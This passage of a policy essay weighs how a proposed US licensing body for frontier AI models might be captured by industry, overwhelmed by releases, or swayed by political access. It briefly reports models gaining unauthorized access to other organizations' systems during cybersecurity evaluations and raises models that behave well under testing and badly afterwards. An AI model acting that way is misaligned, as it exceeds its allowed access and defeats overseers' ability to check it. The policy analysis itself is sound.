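Khan argues that an AI regulator would have to hire from the companies it regulates because the necessary expertise barely exists outside the leading developers, which makes a revolving door close to unavoidable. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a June bill that would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thought that even with that funding, the main constraint would be competing for scarce specialists, since testing a finished model takes much less computing power than training one.

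Industry can also influence regulation long before anyone applies for a licence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. The experts worried most about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. These informed opinions about policymaking cannot show how a licensing official would treat a particular model, but they suggest that a regulator could inherit rules the industry had already softened.

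Technical standards are a likely area for a thinly staffed regulator to defer to the firms it oversees. There is no accepted way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop one with developers' help and use the developers' measurements. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. The Minerals Management Service had a similar problem with standards written by the American Petroleum Institute.

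Even evaluators with good access depend on the developer's cooperation. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that AI doing AI research might account for 80 percent of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

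Competition with China would add to the pressure for quick approval. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are at most six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. A 60-day review could use up much of a company's lead. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". A reviewer who delayed an American model would probably have to explain to senior officials why a Chinese company should be allowed to catch up.

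The number of releases could also overwhelm a small team. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. At that rate, a regulator would have three or four models from Google alone under review at any time if each review took 30 days, or seven if each took 60. Under Gottheimer's bill, a team that could handle only two at once would have to hurry or let the deadline pass.

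Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They think judging models one at a time cannot work because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might later do. Their argument is probably too sweeping for cyberattacks, since testers can try to get a model to break into a computer system. It is more convincing for loss of control, since a model might behave well during a test and badly afterwards.

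The comparison with earlier regulators also has limits, because an AI licensing body with staff as expert as CAISI's testers would be more likely to run out of time than to accept an answer it did not understand.

### The case for blocking or delay

The difficulty of measuring danger could just as easily lead to refusals. If nobody can reliably show whether a model might escape human control, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. The model will usually reach the market if the government must prove it dangerous, and stay off the market if the developer must prove it safe. Patent law puts the burden on the examiner, but an AI law that put it on the developer would probably push a short-staffed body towards delay.

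Fear of blame would influence reviewers in the same way. Officials could trace a serious cyberattack to a particular model within days, and the reviewer who had approved that model would soon be testifying to Congress. Politicians have also noticed public concern about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellect, and a temporary pause on advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. In an NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

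This pressure toward caution is weaker than it seems, because AI developers know which product a review is holding up and have the money to complain about it, unlike patients who never learn that a drug was waiting for approval. The licensing body would probably be cautious in the months after a disaster and less so in quieter years, as happened in offshore drilling.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, expects long queues. In August he attacked the proposed FINRA-style body as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying that the FAA and FDA take years to approve new products. This is roughly true of new aircraft, though manufacturers spend much of that time on their own tests. The FDA's deadlines are shorter, but even 10 months would be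 a long wait for AI models that become outdated within months.

Sacks also predicted that such a body would end in "pure regulatory capture". Queues and capture can occur together if large companies know how to satisfy the regulator and newcomers do not. The newsletter Amuse on X applies this argument to the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, saying that a firm with $5 billion in revenue can keep a scarce assessor on retainer but a laboratory of 12 engineers cannot. The newsletter acknowledges, though, that the bill would not require so small a firm to hire a verifier. Anthropic's June framework also exempts small firms. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only developers that train very large models and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Firms just crossing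 such a threshold would be the most exposed to delay, because they would face their first review without an established relationship with the reviewers.

Political intervention could block a model even if the licensing staff saw no reason to. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline with a single letter, and the government's own testers seem to have had little influence on the decision.

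### Decisions that depend on access

A small licensing body might also be strict with some companies and lenient with others, depending on who could reach the president. The Commerce Department's record on chip exports shows how this might happen. American companies cannot sell certain advanced AI chips to China without a licence. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months and built a close relationship with Trump.

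Lau and colleagues reported that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Tencent's share of the approved chips was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000. The Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies.

Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer. Commerce Department agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months on suspicion of smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies on November 23, after the case became a public scandal.

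This sequence shows that denying by default cannot restrain an agency when the president wants approval. It does not prove that lobbying changed the decisions, because Trump may have favoured the chip sales on their merits, and agencies often refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. Gottheimer's bill would have the same department write the rules for AI reviews, and the FRONTIER Act would have it license the verifiers.

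Access can also affect whether a regulator exists. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

Favouritism would be hard to detect. Economists could measure how lenient patent examiners were because they had 1.4 million applications to compare. An AI licensing body might decide only 20 or 30 cases a year, each involving a different model, and could nearly always give a technical reason for treating two companies differently.

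### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and argues that with so few, the government could assess models itself instead of building a private industry of assessors. A team of 50 would have ten people for each company, more support than the engineer who handled the Macondo permits had. But each refusal would be a major political event. MMS could reject one BP request without threatening the oil industry, whereas blocking a leading model could affect hundreds of millions of users and one of the country's most valuable companies.

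A developer can also change an AI model after approval, by retraining it, giving it new tools or loosening its filters, much more easily than a drugmaker can change a medicine. Gottheimer's bill requires another review after a "substantial" modification, so somebody will have to decide which ones qualify. If developers judge first, they will have the same reason to play changes down that Boeing's employees had with MCAS. If every update qualifies, the queue for review could become unmanageable.

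Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run a copy. A regulator that wrongly approved such a model could not undo the release. Khan notes that the developer also has no way to observe incidents once the weights are public.

The biggest difference is that an AI model can do damage before its developer asks to release it. Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Freedom Bunker cites people familiar with internal debates who say that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more capable than anything they have sold. An AI developer can use an unreleased model to help build its next one, whereas a drug company cannot treat the public with a medicine still in its laboratory. Gottheimer's review comes before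 release or deployment, so it might miss models that a developer uses only internally. Amodei's plan covers those models, which makes it stronger on this point but would give the regulator much more to review.

### Remedies and their costs

Denying a licence by default would close the gap in Gottheimer's bill, because a developer could no longer release a model just because the agency missed its deadline. But it would also mean longer waits for products that are mostly safe, including models that could help organizations find and repair weaknesses in their software. If the licence covered only release, developers would also have a reason to keep a model in-house for longer. As a compromise, Khan suggests a time-limited extension when the agency misses a deadline. That would give an overloaded agency more time without letting it put off a decision forever, but it would still need enough staff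 to use the time.

The law could also stop the review clock while the agency waits for missing information. This would remove developers' incentive to answer slowly and ease the last-minute pressure that seems to have weakened some drug reviews. But the clock may then stay stopped for months, as it has in EPA's reviews of new chemicals. An AI law could limit such delays by allowing the agency to stop the clock only for a specific written request, restarting it when the answer arrives, and requiring the agency to publish how many days it had stopped each review. Developers would still not know when they could release a product.

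Amuse on X wants assessors to give written reasons whenever they reject a developer, so that courts and rival evaluators can test the decision. That is fair to developers, but if only rejections required reasons, approval would become the easier way to finish a case, as it is at the patent office. Requiring reasons for approvals too would remove that incentive and create a record of what the reviewer had checked and which of the developer's claims she had accepted without checking.

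Publishing written reasons for each decision would take little staff time because there would be so few applicants. If five developers each submitted six models a year and each statement took a week to write, one person could write them all in 30 weeks. The agency would need to keep some details secret, and opponents would use the published parts in lawsuits. Written reasons would also do little to make up for a shortage of expertise, since a reviewer who doesn't understand a test can copy the developer's explanation of it.

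Random re-checks deal with that weakness better. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported pollution far more honestly under rules that included random re-checks. With only five developers, an AI regulator would do better to sample individual test results than whole companies. Suppose a developer's safety report rests on 100 results, ten of them wrong. If testers repeat five chosen at random, they have a 42 percent chance of finding at least one error. Repeating 20 raises the chance to 90 percent.

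Reproducing results takes skilled testers' time, secure computers and full access to the model. Some results would also be expensive to reproduce, especially those from long experiments or studies with human volunteers. And repeating a sample works best when errors are common. If only one of the 100 results were wrong, repeating 20 would leave an 80 percent chance of missing it, even if it were the one that mattered most.

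Re-checks also cover only what a developer hands over. Boeing never gave the FAA its worrying simulator result on MCAS, so no sample of its submissions would have included it. Evaluators who work inside the company, as Amodei proposes, would be more likely to hear about such a result. But they would have to come from the same small group of specialists that the licensing body needs, and after a year of sharing an office with the developers, they might find the developers harder to doubt.
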